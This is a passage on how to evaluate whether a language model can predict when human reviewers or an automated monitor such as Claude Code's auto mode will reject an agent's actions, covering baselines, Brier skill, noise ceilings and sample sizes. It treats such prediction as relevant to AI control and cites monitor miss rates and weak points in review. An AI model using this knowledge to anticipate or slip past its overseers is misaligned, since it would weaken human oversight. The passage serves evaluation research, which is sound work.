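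Even with the right baselines, a single combined skill can hide where a model does well. Plans account for 89% of the baseline's total error in this example, because their outcomes are much less certain. A model with a skill of 0.20 on plans and none on prompts would therefore have a combined skill of 0.18, while a model with the reverse would have 0.02. Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the United States. The forecasts scored about 0.415 when the researchers pooled all locations, but 0.28 when they scored places with similar rainfall together and then averaged the results. The pooled score gave more weight to wetter places, where the forecasts were better. For reviews, it is safest to report skill on prompts and plans separately.

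A suitable baseline matters even more when a test includes planted cases. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary actions and 100 planted dangerous commands, and a forecaster can only recognise which commands are dangerous. If the overseer is a person who rejects 3% of the ordinary actions and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the forecaster has a skill of 0.03 against the overall rate. If the overseer is a monitor that blocks 0.4% of the ordinary actions and 89% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's evaluations of auto mode, the forecaster has a skill of 0.84. A reader who saw only the second score would think the model understood the monitor extremely well, when it had only recognised which commands were dangerous.

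### A ladder of baseline forecasters

The meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that a weather forecast has value only if it does better than stating "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts" (quoted in Murphy). For reviews, the equivalent facts are those someone could work out from past verdicts and published rules without studying the individual case. Researchers can include these facts in a series of baselines.

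| Baseline forecaster | Information it uses | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | The share of earlier actions the overseer rejected | It distinguishes between actions in some way |
| Rate by action type | Whether the action is a plan, a deletion, a test run and so on | It distinguishes between actions of the same type |
| Rate by reviewer | Who is deciding | Its skill goes beyond knowing who is strict |
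| Rate by time in session | The number of earlier prompts and any recent rejections | Its skill goes beyond knowing when people stop looking closely |
| Small statistical model | All of the above, plus features such as the words in the command | Its skill goes beyond surface features |
| Written policy | The overseer's rules, applied literally | It can predict how the overseer interprets or departs from the rules |

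Reviewers differ in their habits and settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Settings also affect which actions people review. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. Someone who has allowed all routine commands will see mostly unusual ones, and may reject a larger share of prompts than a stricter colleague who sees everything. A baseline that uses the reviewer's own past approval rate accounts for both habits and settings.

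CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an online guide for meteorologists, lists "persistence" among the usual baselines. A persistence forecast assumes that conditions will stay as they were last observed, which in a review test means predicting that the developer will repeat her last verdict. If she rejects 3% of prompts independently of one another, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.058, twice that of a constant 3% forecast, because it usually gets both the rejection and the approval after it wrong. Recent verdicts are more useful as one input among several. A developer who has just stopped a bad command may look harder at the next few, so a baseline can slightly raise its predicted chance of rejection for those.

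A small statistical model, commonly logistic regression, can combine all this information. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the total into a probability. The features might include the type of action, the reviewer, the number of earlier prompts, the length of the command, and whether it contains words such as "delete" or "force". The model cannot work out what the command would do to this particular project.

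Pacchiardi and colleagues built such models for a related task, predicting from the text of a question whether a language model would answer it correctly. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of statistical model, and fitted each combination to each of 41 language models. Most of the 492 resulting predictors were only slightly better or worse than a constant forecast. The best had an AUC near 0.7 and a score of about 0.15 on a scale similar to skill, where 0 equals the constant forecast and 1 is perfect. They also found prediction harder on questions from a different benchmark. These results suggest that a surface-feature baseline can be easy to beat, but it may be harder to beat on reviews, because many review rules refer to things visible in the command itself.

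When the overseer is a monitor that flags actions whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold, the statistical baseline can learn from the scores as well as the flags. Baggio and Muzy compared the two approaches on weather in south-eastern France, training some models only on whether the wind or rain had exceeded a threshold and others on the measured amounts. The advantage of using the measured amounts grew as the events became rarer. A monitor's scores just below the threshold could help in the same way, because 1,000 actions may include only a few flags, but every action has a score. If the language model under test is given past scores, the baseline should have them too.

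The written policy contains rules but no rates, so it needs a different approach. Anthropic describes more than twenty default rules for what auto mode should block, such as switching off logging or pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. It also describes exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. A literal forecaster predicts a block whenever a rule matches and no exception does. To turn these predictions into probabilities, researchers can check how often the monitor followed the rules in the past. Suppose the rules matched 50 of 1,000 earlier actions, and the monitor blocked 40 of those and 10 of the other 950. The literal forecaster would predict an 80% chance of a block when a rule matches and about a 1% chance otherwise. If those rates continued, its skill against the overall block rate of 5% would be 0.62. A language model would have to exceed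 that score before researchers could conclude that it does more than read the rules.

The literal forecaster will make errors where the overseer uses judgement. Auto mode also considers whether the user authorised the action, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. Using only the rules, the literal forecaster would predict a block in those cases. A model that correctly gave them a lower chance of being blocked would have learned something about how this monitor interprets requests. That skill is control-relevant, meaning that it could change how far people can rely on the review.

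The hardest baseline to beat can depend on the overseer. The policy may be the hardest for a monitor and almost useless for a developer who approves nearly everything. Researchers should list all the baselines in the plan, choose the one that does best on earlier verdicts as the main comparison, and report the model's skill against each. Otherwise they could compare the model with whichever baseline makes it look best. They may also add another language model's forecasts, but beating those supports a different conclusion.

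### Fitting the baselines on earlier verdicts

A baseline forecaster should use only information that was available before the verdicts it predicts. Researchers often calculate approval rates from the test data as a shortcut. This can make a baseline look much better than it is, especially if it divides the cases into many small groups.

Suppose 100 reviewers each judge ten actions, and every reviewer has the same 3% chance of rejecting any action. Most will reject none, and some will reject one or two by chance, so differences between their rejection rates are only noise. If researchers calculate each reviewer's rate from these verdicts and use it to forecast the same verdicts, the average Brier score will be about 0.0262, which is a skill of 0.10 against a constant forecast of 3%. If they use the rates to forecast each reviewer's next ten verdicts, the score will be about 0.0320 and the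 skill −0.10. A language model with a Brier score of 0.0255 would have a skill of 0.12 against the constant forecast, but 0.03 against the first version of the reviewer-rate baseline and 0.20 against the second. Both versions are poor baselines, the first because it uses the verdicts it is forecasting and the second because ten verdicts are too few to estimate a reviewer's rate reliably.

A better baseline blends each reviewer's rate with the overall rate. For example, it can treat the overall rate as if it were 50 extra verdicts:

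forecast = (her rejections + 50 × 0.03) ÷ (her verdicts + 50)

A reviewer who has rejected one of ten actions then gets a forecast of 4.2% instead of 10%. One who has rejected 100 of 1,000 gets 9.7%, because her longer record is strong evidence that she really is stricter. Researchers can choose this number, 50 here, by trying several values on earlier verdicts and keeping the one that predicts best.

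In 1889, Clayton criticised Gilbert for measuring skill against the frequency of events during the test period rather than in earlier years. Murphy agrees that using the test period understates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for recognising that the event has become more or less common. Suppose a developer rejected 3% of commands last quarter and rejects 10% this quarter. A constant forecast of 3% would have a Brier score of 0.0949 this quarter, and a constant forecast of 10% would have a score of 0.0900. A model that noticed only that she had become stricter could therefore have a skill of up to 0.05 against the old rate.

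That is impressive if the model inferred it from the commands, but trivial if the model was given her recent verdicts and the baseline wasn't. The baseline should therefore update whenever the model receives new verdicts.

Hamill and Juras recommend checking the whole calculation by scoring the baseline's own forecasts and confirming that their skill is 0. In a review test, researchers can run the type-only forecaster through the same code as the language model. If its skill against the rates by type is 0.20, the code is probably still comparing it with the overall rate.

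### Whether reading patterns counts as anticipation

Someone could object that these comparisons exclude part of the ability they are meant to test, because people anticipate one another largely by noticing patterns. A colleague who says "she never approves deletions on a Friday" is anticipating her decision, even though a table of past verdicts would show the same pattern. If researchers keep adding patterns to the baseline, they may eventually conclude that a model that predicts nearly every verdict has no skill. The objection is especially strong for oversight, because a weakness in a review is just as serious when it is easy to find.

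A good raw score and a good skill score support different claims. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.134 on the 500 prompts and 500 plans, the same as the forecaster who knows only whether each item is a prompt or a plan. This score is good evidence that the verdicts are partly predictable and that the model's forecasts reflect this. It gives no reason to think that the model can tell which plans a user will reject. To support that claim, the model would need a positive skill score relative to forecasts that use only the approval rate for each type.

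The two claims also call for different responses. If people catch far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, any agent that counts prompts could predict this, so the weakness is in the review process. Whichever model it uses, the team might reduce the number of prompts or send late ones to a second reviewer. If one model predicts verdicts that no simple pattern explains, the team has learned something about that model and may need to reconsider how much it relies on reviews of that model's actions.

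A skill of zero can be informative when the model had less information than the baseline. Suppose researchers fit a statistical model to 10,000 of a team's verdicts, and a language model given only the proposed actions does equally well. The language model must already have learned a good deal about what reviewers tend to reject. Comparing it with a baseline that had the same limited information, such as a constant forecast at a rate taken from other teams, would show the benefit of that general knowledge, while the comparison with the fitted model shows no demonstrated advantage over someone with access to the team's records.

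## Reviewer disagreement and sample size

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, but no forecaster can expect to reach 1 if reviewers would give different verdicts on the same action. Suppose a company assigns each request at random to one of several hundred reviewers, and 30% of them would reject a certain deletion. The best forecast is a 30% chance of rejection, which has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Even a forecaster who knew how every reviewer would decide could not do better without knowing which one would get the request. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any forecaster could expect, given that reviewers disagree with one another and with themselves.

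### Half the disagreement rate

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer rejects an action. Stating p gives the lowest possible expected Brier score, p(1 − p). Now suppose two reviewers judge the action independently. They disagree if the first rejects it and the second approves it, or the reverse. The chance of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is exactly twice the lowest score. The same relation holds for averages over many actions, so

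lowest expected Brier score = disagreement rate ÷ 2

Researchers can therefore estimate the limit without knowing p for any single action, as long as they have two verdicts on each.

In the test with 500 prompts and 500 plans, a constant forecast of 21% had a Brier score of 0.166. If pairs of reviewers disagree on 20% of the items, the lowest expected score is 0.10, so the highest attainable skill is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.166, or about 0.40. The forecaster who knew only whether each item was a prompt or a plan had a skill of about 0.20, roughly half of that maximum. If the baseline is instead the rate for each type, which scored 0.134, the highest attainable skill is about 0.25, and a model with a skill of 0.10 has achieved about 40% of it.

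The derivation assumes that both reviewers are drawn at random from the pool that supplies the test's verdicts, see the same information under the same conditions, and decide separately. If they discuss the case first, they will disagree less often and the estimated limit will be too low. It also assumes that the forecaster doesn't know which reviewer will decide. Suppose half the reviewers reject every deletion on a shared server and the other half allow them all. Two random reviewers disagree half the time, which gives a limit of 0.25, but a forecaster who knows the reviewer's name could score 0.

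If a forecaster knows the reviewer, the relevant figure is how often the reviewer would contradict herself. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) distinguish *intra-observer* studies, where one person judges the same cases again, from *inter-observer* studies, where different people judge them. Intra-observer figures are hard to get for permission prompts because a developer may remember her first answer.

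The formula, half the disagreement rate, is also convenient because it is unbiased even with only two verdicts per case. The limit on accuracy is harder to estimate. Suppose every action has a 30% chance of rejection. The best strategy is always to predict approval, which is wrong 30% of the time. If researchers treat the share of rejections among two verdicts as the true probability, they will estimate this error rate at 21% on average, because two reviewers often agree by luck and make a case look certain. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this method never overstates the lowest error rate on average, and that the bias shrinks with more labels per case.

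A biased choice of cases can still distort the estimate. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR included only changes that an earlier reviewer had approved, so the other 32% is the rejection rate for approved changes. If reviewers reject a share r of all changes, the limit is 0.32 × (1 − r). Treating 32% as the disagreement rate for all changes would put the limit at 0.16, which is correct only if reviewers reject half of them. The review conditions also differed, because the maintainers were judging old code without the automated checks they normally rely on.

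*Noise ceilings* also depend on what counts as noise. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) separates real ambiguity from annotators' mistakes and finds that the ceiling varies substantially with the estimation method. It therefore claims that a classifier reaches a given share of the ceiling only if this holds at the conservative end of the range, and otherwise reports an interval. Researchers who forecast verdicts should leave reviewers' mistakes in when estimating the ceiling, because an accidental "no" still blocks the action and is at least as hard to predict as a deliberate one.

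### What kappa measures

Studies of reviewers often report *kappa*, which compares their disagreement with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate and disagree on 3, or 15%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, they would disagree 48% of the time, so *Cohen's kappa* is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.48, or 0.69. The *intraclass kappa*, which assumes that both reviewers use the same overall rate, is 0.68.

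The intraclass version of kappa is useful for forecasting tests because it equals the highest attainable Brier skill. If the overall rejection rate is r, a forecaster who always states r scores r(1 − r), which is half the chance disagreement of 2r(1 − r). The lowest attainable score is half the observed disagreement. The ratio of the lowest attainable score to the constant forecaster's score is therefore observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, the same fraction as in kappa. In the example with prompts and plans, the intraclass kappa is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.332, which is again 0.40. Cohen's kappa is never lower than the intraclass version for a yes-or-no judgement, so it can slightly overstate the limit if one reviewer is stricter than the other.

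When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers usually agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". With 27 agreements on "yes" and 26 on "no", it would have been 0.77. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that rare verdicts affect less. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81.

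For a forecasting test, kappa is more informative than raw agreement. When nearly all verdicts are the same, a constant forecast already captures most of the agreement, and kappa measures how much is left to predict. If reviewers reject 3% of commands and agree on 95%, the highest attainable skill is only 0.14. The well-calibrated model from the 1,000-action example, with its low skill of 0.12, would have achieved nearly nine-tenths of that. If reviewers agree on 98% instead, the limit rises to 0.66, and the same model would have achieved less than a fifth of it.

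Such small disagreement rates are hard to measure. If a second reviewer judges 200 random commands and disagrees on 10, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 2.7% to 9%. With a 3% rejection rate, the highest attainable skill could then be anything from 0 to 0.54, so the researchers could not tell whether the model was close to the limit.

### Human and automated reviewers

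*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an unusually large test of human disagreement. The machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a random 10% of its 2021 submissions to two committees that did not know about each other. The committees made different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%, so the highest attainable skill is about 0.34. This limit is slightly too high because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, it is about 0.31.

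The same experiment also shows that rare flags can be hard to predict. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other set flagged 22, but both flagged only 3 of the same papers. Although the committees agreed on whether to flag 96% of papers, the highest attainable skill is about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

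Reviewers of AI agents' work don't seem to agree much better. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether each of 40 analyses by AI agents contained major errors. Their average AC1 was 0.30, which for a yes-or-no judgement means that two reviewers disagreed on at least 35% of the analyses. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 for two reviewers of an agent's findings. For findings about grants, one reviewer often edited an entry that the other rejected. A test that counts every substantive edit as a rejection would treat those pairs of verdicts as agreements, so the rule for coding verdicts can change the ceiling.

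There is less evidence on permission decisions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reports a kappa of 0.52 for three reviewers of 125 actions by coding agents, but a language model played all three reviewers, using one cautious persona, one pragmatic persona and one that was strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects the personas' different instructions, and a forecaster who knew which persona would decide could probably exceed the limit on accuracy that the kappa seems to imply. Turan also chose mainly difficult actions, which would tend to produce more disagreement than ordinary work. This kappa is therefore not a usable estimate of agreement among developers.

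Turan also found, in a simulation, that sending every action to a reviewer can let through more dangerous actions than sending about two-thirds of them. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan assumed this curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting when a real developer will tire.

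Automated overseers can be far more consistent. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grade answers about solar cells as correct or incorrect, then regrade a random 300. It repeated its verdict 99.7% of the time when given the correct answer for comparison, and 97.3% when given only the question and the answer under review. In the second condition it accepted 23% of all answers, so the 2.7% disagreement rate gives a highest attainable skill of about 0.92, compared with 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees.

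This judge was consistent but not especially accurate. When it wasn't given the correct answers, its kappa against the truth was only 0.557, and it rejected 30.7% of the answers that were right. Someone could therefore predict its verdicts much better by learning its habits than by learning which answers were correct. A forecaster can also learn more about the mistakes of a consistent monitor than about those of a pool of inconsistent human reviewers. The estimate depends on the conditions staying fixed. When Han and colleagues compared two ways of grouping answers into grading sessions, the judge gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time.

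### How many reviews a test needs

At a 3% rejection rate, 1,000 reviews produce about 30 rejections. In the 1,000-action example, the top tenth of forecasts contained 70% of the rejections, but the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 52% to 83%, even if the verdicts are independent.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for models that predict rare illnesses. *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes that researchers often treat the number of events, rather than the number of patients, as the effective sample size. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. At a 3% rejection rate for permission prompts, collecting 100 rejections would take about 3,300 reviews, and collecting 200 would take about 6,700.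 Users reject 39% of plans, so collecting 100 rejections would take about 260 reviews.

A small test can mislead even when its outcomes are fairly balanced. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulates tests of a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom have the outcome. The calibration curves vary so much between samples that a single test could make the model appear to need correcting.

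These recommendations are only a starting point, because the required sample size depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. A more reliable method is to simulate the planned test many times with plausible forecasts and rejection rates, then choose a sample size that usually gives a clear answer.

### Testing the difference from a baseline

Researchers should compare the model with its baseline on each action, because both are predicting the same verdict. They subtract the model's squared error from the baseline's, then average the differences. In the 1,000-action example, the baseline always forecasts 3%.

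| Model's forecast and verdict | Actions | Baseline's squared error | Model's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, approved | 891 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | +0.0008 |
| 1%, rejected | 9 | 0.9409 | 0.9801 | −0.0392 |
| 21%, approved | 79 | 0.0009 | 0.0441 | −0.0432 |
| 21%, rejected | 21 | 0.9409 | 0.6241 | +0.3168 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.0291 | 0.0255 | +0.0036 |

If the actions are independent, the average difference has a *standard error* (the typical amount by which an estimate varies from sample to sample) of 0.0015. The improvement of 0.0036 is more than twice that, so it counts as significant. If researchers ignored the pairing and treated the two Brier scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be 0.0065, which is too large to detect the improvement. Pairing helps because an unexpected rejection raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other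 removes most of that shared effect.

Averaging repeated forecasts can reduce the standard error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that paired comparisons on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which falls to 1 or 2 if researchers also average repeated answers.

Both calculations for the 1,000 actions assume independence, which is rarely true of reviews. A strict developer may reject several commands that the model expected her to approve, and a session about deleting old files may contain twenty similar requests. If the model misjudges one, it will probably misjudge others, so the twenty verdicts contain less information than twenty from different sessions. When each reviewer judges m actions, and the score differences for two of her actions have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor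 of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 reviewers judging 50 actions each, a within-reviewer correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the standard error by 2.4, from 0.0015 to 0.0036. That is as large as the improvement itself, so the model's advantage is no longer significant. The 1,000 reviews are worth about 170 independent ones. If 100 reviewers had judged ten actions each, the factor would have been 1.4, so recruiting more reviewers is better than collecting more verdicts from the same few.

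Errors of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work that found that typical standard errors in such evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

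The usual remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*, which keeps each reviewer's actions together:

1. From the 20 reviewers, draw 20 at random, allowing repeats, and include all the actions of each reviewer drawn.
2. Calculate the average score difference for this new sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the data support a difference from the baseline for reviewers like these. Han and colleagues used the same approach, resampling whole questions so that the six systems' answers to each stayed together. When a test has only one developer, researchers can resample her sessions, but the result applies only to her.

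The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. METR's study resampled individual code changes, so its intervals do not show how much the results would vary with different maintainers. Resampling the maintainers would hardly have helped, because resampling four people gives only 35 different combinations. With so few reviewers, reporting each one's results separately is more informative.

### When overseers change

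All these calculations assume that the overseer reviews the same way throughout the test. But people tire, which may be why the testers caught less late in a session than early on. Companies also rewrite their review policies, and METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code under review.

Monitors can change abruptly. After the AI safety company Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic gave the monitor more context about the environment it protects. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The old version had missed 12% of all the attacks in the exercise. If it missed the same share of the unseen ones, the update changed about 8% of the verdicts on them. Han and colleagues' judge changed at most 2.7% of its verdicts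 when the same test was repeated. The two systems and tasks are not directly comparable, but an update could easily change more verdicts than a monitor's ordinary inconsistency does.

Updating the monitor in the middle of a test can also distort the noise ceiling. Suppose a monitor contradicts itself on 2% of actions, and an update changes its usual verdict on another 8%. If researchers compare verdicts from before and after the update, they will find about 10% disagreement and set the lowest attainable score at 0.05. The true limit for either version is 0.01, so a good forecaster could score below the researchers' estimated minimum.

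Ushio and colleagues found an error of this type in image recognition. Their estimate of the lowest possible error rate was higher than the rate an existing model had already achieved. This happened because the people who repeated the labeling saw smaller, blurrier pictures than those used for the original labels.

To keep the ceiling accurate, researchers should collect the second verdicts during the same period as the first. They should also record the date of every baseline and ceiling and, for a monitor, the version number. To detect drift, they can run the monitor twice on a fixed set of actions on the same day and count how many verdicts differ. If a run a month later differs from the first on many more verdicts, the monitor has probably changed, and they should re-estimate the baselines and the ceiling.

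## Deciding what a high or low score shows

If a model's forecasts of a developer's verdicts clearly beat every baseline and the researchers have ruled out chance, the model may have learned what this developer objects to. It could also score well by knowing only that most reviewers dislike irreversible commands, or by judging each command itself and assuming that she will agree. Unlike knowledge of her own habits, knowledge of reviewers in general would also help the model predict her replacement's verdicts.

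### This overseer or reviewers in general

As one check, the researchers show the model the same actions and ask how likely a typical reviewer, rather than the developer, is to reject each one. If these forecasts predict the developer's verdicts as well as the forecasts made for her, the model has shown no knowledge of her in particular.

Another check is to score the forecasts for one overseer against a different overseer's verdicts. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 300 actions, and each rejects 60% of the 100 deletions. A rejects 30% of the 100 software installations and 10% of the 100 changes to settings, while B rejects 10% of the installations and 30% of the changes to settings. A model that knows these rates makes one set of forecasts for A, one for B, and one for a typical reviewer (60%, 20% and 20%). The table gives the expected skill of these forecasts against a constant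 forecast of 33%, although a real test would use stronger baselines.

| Forecasts made for | Skill on A's verdicts | Skill on B's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Reviewer B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| A typical reviewer | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The forecasts for A have a skill of 0.19 on A's verdicts but only 0.07 on B's, so they contain some information specific to A. The drop overstates how much, since forecasts for a typical reviewer already have a skill of 0.16, and knowing A adds only 0.03. The drop is larger than that because, on installations and settings, the forecasts for A miss B's rates by 20 points and the typical-reviewer forecasts miss by 10. The score squares errors, so the larger miss is penalized four times as heavily.

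*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar exaggeration in a system that uses a user's history to help sort news articles into categories. Replacing the history with a random user's lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 69.2%. But a version trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points. Much of the 10.2-point drop occurred because the random user's articles were usually about different topics. The researchers also compared accuracy using each user's own history with accuracy using a similar user's. The user's own history gave accuracy 3.2 points higher for users in the training data and 0.65 points higher for new users, and the confidence interval for new users included zero.

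For reviews, A and B should therefore judge the same actions. If researchers instead swap the past verdicts given to the model, they should take the replacements from a reviewer who handles similar work. *Less Is Personal* (2026) goes further by replacing individual records with another user's records of similar content, but it warns that even this does not isolate the causal effect of the user's identity.

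The actions on which A and B disagree are especially informative, because knowing that an action is generally risky doesn't help predict which reviewer rejected it. Researchers can count how often the model gave the higher chance of rejection to the reviewer who rejected the action, with ties counting as half. In the example, the model would score about 67%, while forecasts for a typical reviewer would score 50% because they are the same for A and B. If one reviewer is stricter overall, the model needs to beat a rule that always picks the stricter one.

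He, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran very similar checks in *PERSONAJUDGE*, but on preferences rather than approvals. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and choose one reply or neither. Language models then predicted each annotator's choices from a few of that person's earlier ones. The models were more accurate with these examples than with examples from other annotators, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so they learned something about the individual. However, they did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer.

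He et al. also examined the items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. A forecaster that always predicts the majority answer gets all of these wrong. The models matched the annotator on 36.7% of them for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness, but random guessing among the three answers would match about 33%, so these figures add little evidence that the models can predict how an individual annotator differs from the majority.

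The choice of score can also hide a model's ability to distinguish between individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models that imitate individual survey respondents. Their accuracy was 0.748 with a detailed personal profile, 0.746 with demographic details only, and 0.734 with no personal information. But the models predicted how people's answers would differ from one another markedly better with detailed profiles than with demographics. Conversely, a low average error doesn't show that a model can distinguish between individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting answers to personality questionnaires often stayed close to how people in general answer.

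### The same material, a different model

Researchers can also give the actions, the policy and the past verdicts to an unrelated model. If it predicts the reviewers' decisions as well as the tested model does, the tested model's accuracy comes from that material, and anyone with the same record could probably match it.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses a more detailed version of this comparison. A model writes a sentence and judges its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. The same model, without access to the original session, then makes the judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone, and so do other models. A review test could compare three forecasters in the same way:

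- the agent that proposed the command, in its original session
- a new session of the same model, which sees only the written record
- a different model, which sees the same record

If the original session predicts best, it contains useful information that the record lacks. If both sessions of the agent's model predict equally well and beat the different model, the advantage comes from the agent's model itself.

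A model that predicts a monitor's decisions better than other models do may be more capable, or it may resemble the monitor. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research arguing that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model might therefore predict a monitor well because both come from the same company, even if it learned nothing from the monitor's past decisions. Researchers can check this by adding a monitor from another company and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

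The evidence is mixed on whether models have an advantage even in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answers did.

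### Changing the written policy

If a model's forecasts are based on how an overseer applies a policy, they should change when the policy changes, but only for the actions the change affects. When the overseer is a monitor, researchers can test this by running the monitor on the same actions under the old and new policies and comparing its verdicts with the model's forecasts.

Suppose a policy forbids deleting any branch on the shared server, and a new version allows it if the branch's work is already part of the main project.

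| Action | Blocked under old policy | Blocked under new policy | Average old forecast | Average new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a branch already in the main project | 90% | 20% | 85% | 30% |
| Deleting any other branch | 90% | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Everything else | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The forecasts fell by 55 points for the deletions that the new policy allows, close to the actual fall of 70. But they also fell by 35 points for the other deletions, which the monitor blocked as often as before. The forecasts reflected the looser rule on deletions but wrongly extended the exception to deletions it doesn't cover.

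Researchers should reword a rule without changing its meaning and confirm that the forecasts stay about the same. They also need some cases in which the monitor departs from the literal policy, because otherwise a forecaster that only matches rules would pass too. If they compare human reviewers' verdicts before and after a policy change, they could mistake the effects of tiredness or a change in the work for the effect of the new policy. Assigning reviewers at random to the old or new policy avoids this, though a developer who approves nearly everything may give the same verdicts under either policy.

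### *Strangers to Themselves*

The most complete example of such controls is Blandfort and Pawar's study of how well language models predict their own behaviour. They did not ask any model to predict a reviewer's verdict, so applying their controls to overseers extends their work.

The researchers used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules. Each evaluation has several conditions. In one evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disputed it. They compared the model's predicted rates with its actual rates across subjects. There were twelve model entries: six smaller models, and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with reasoning both on and off. The table gives average correlations on held-out test data.

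| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour | Equivalent in a review test |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 | A forecast for this overseer from a description of the work |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 | A forecast for this overseer from the exact actions |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same items | +0.28 | A forecast for a typical reviewer |
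| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.35 | Forecasts for other reviewers, averaged |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | Other reviewers' verdicts on the same actions |

Asking a model about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself, and the difference was too small to show that either question was better. Without the controls, the rise from +0.04 to +0.24 might look like self-knowledge that appears once a model has enough detail.

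The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers reduces noise, which probably explains part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, between individual models, each model's answers had an average correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so the answers were hardly more accurate about the model that gave them.

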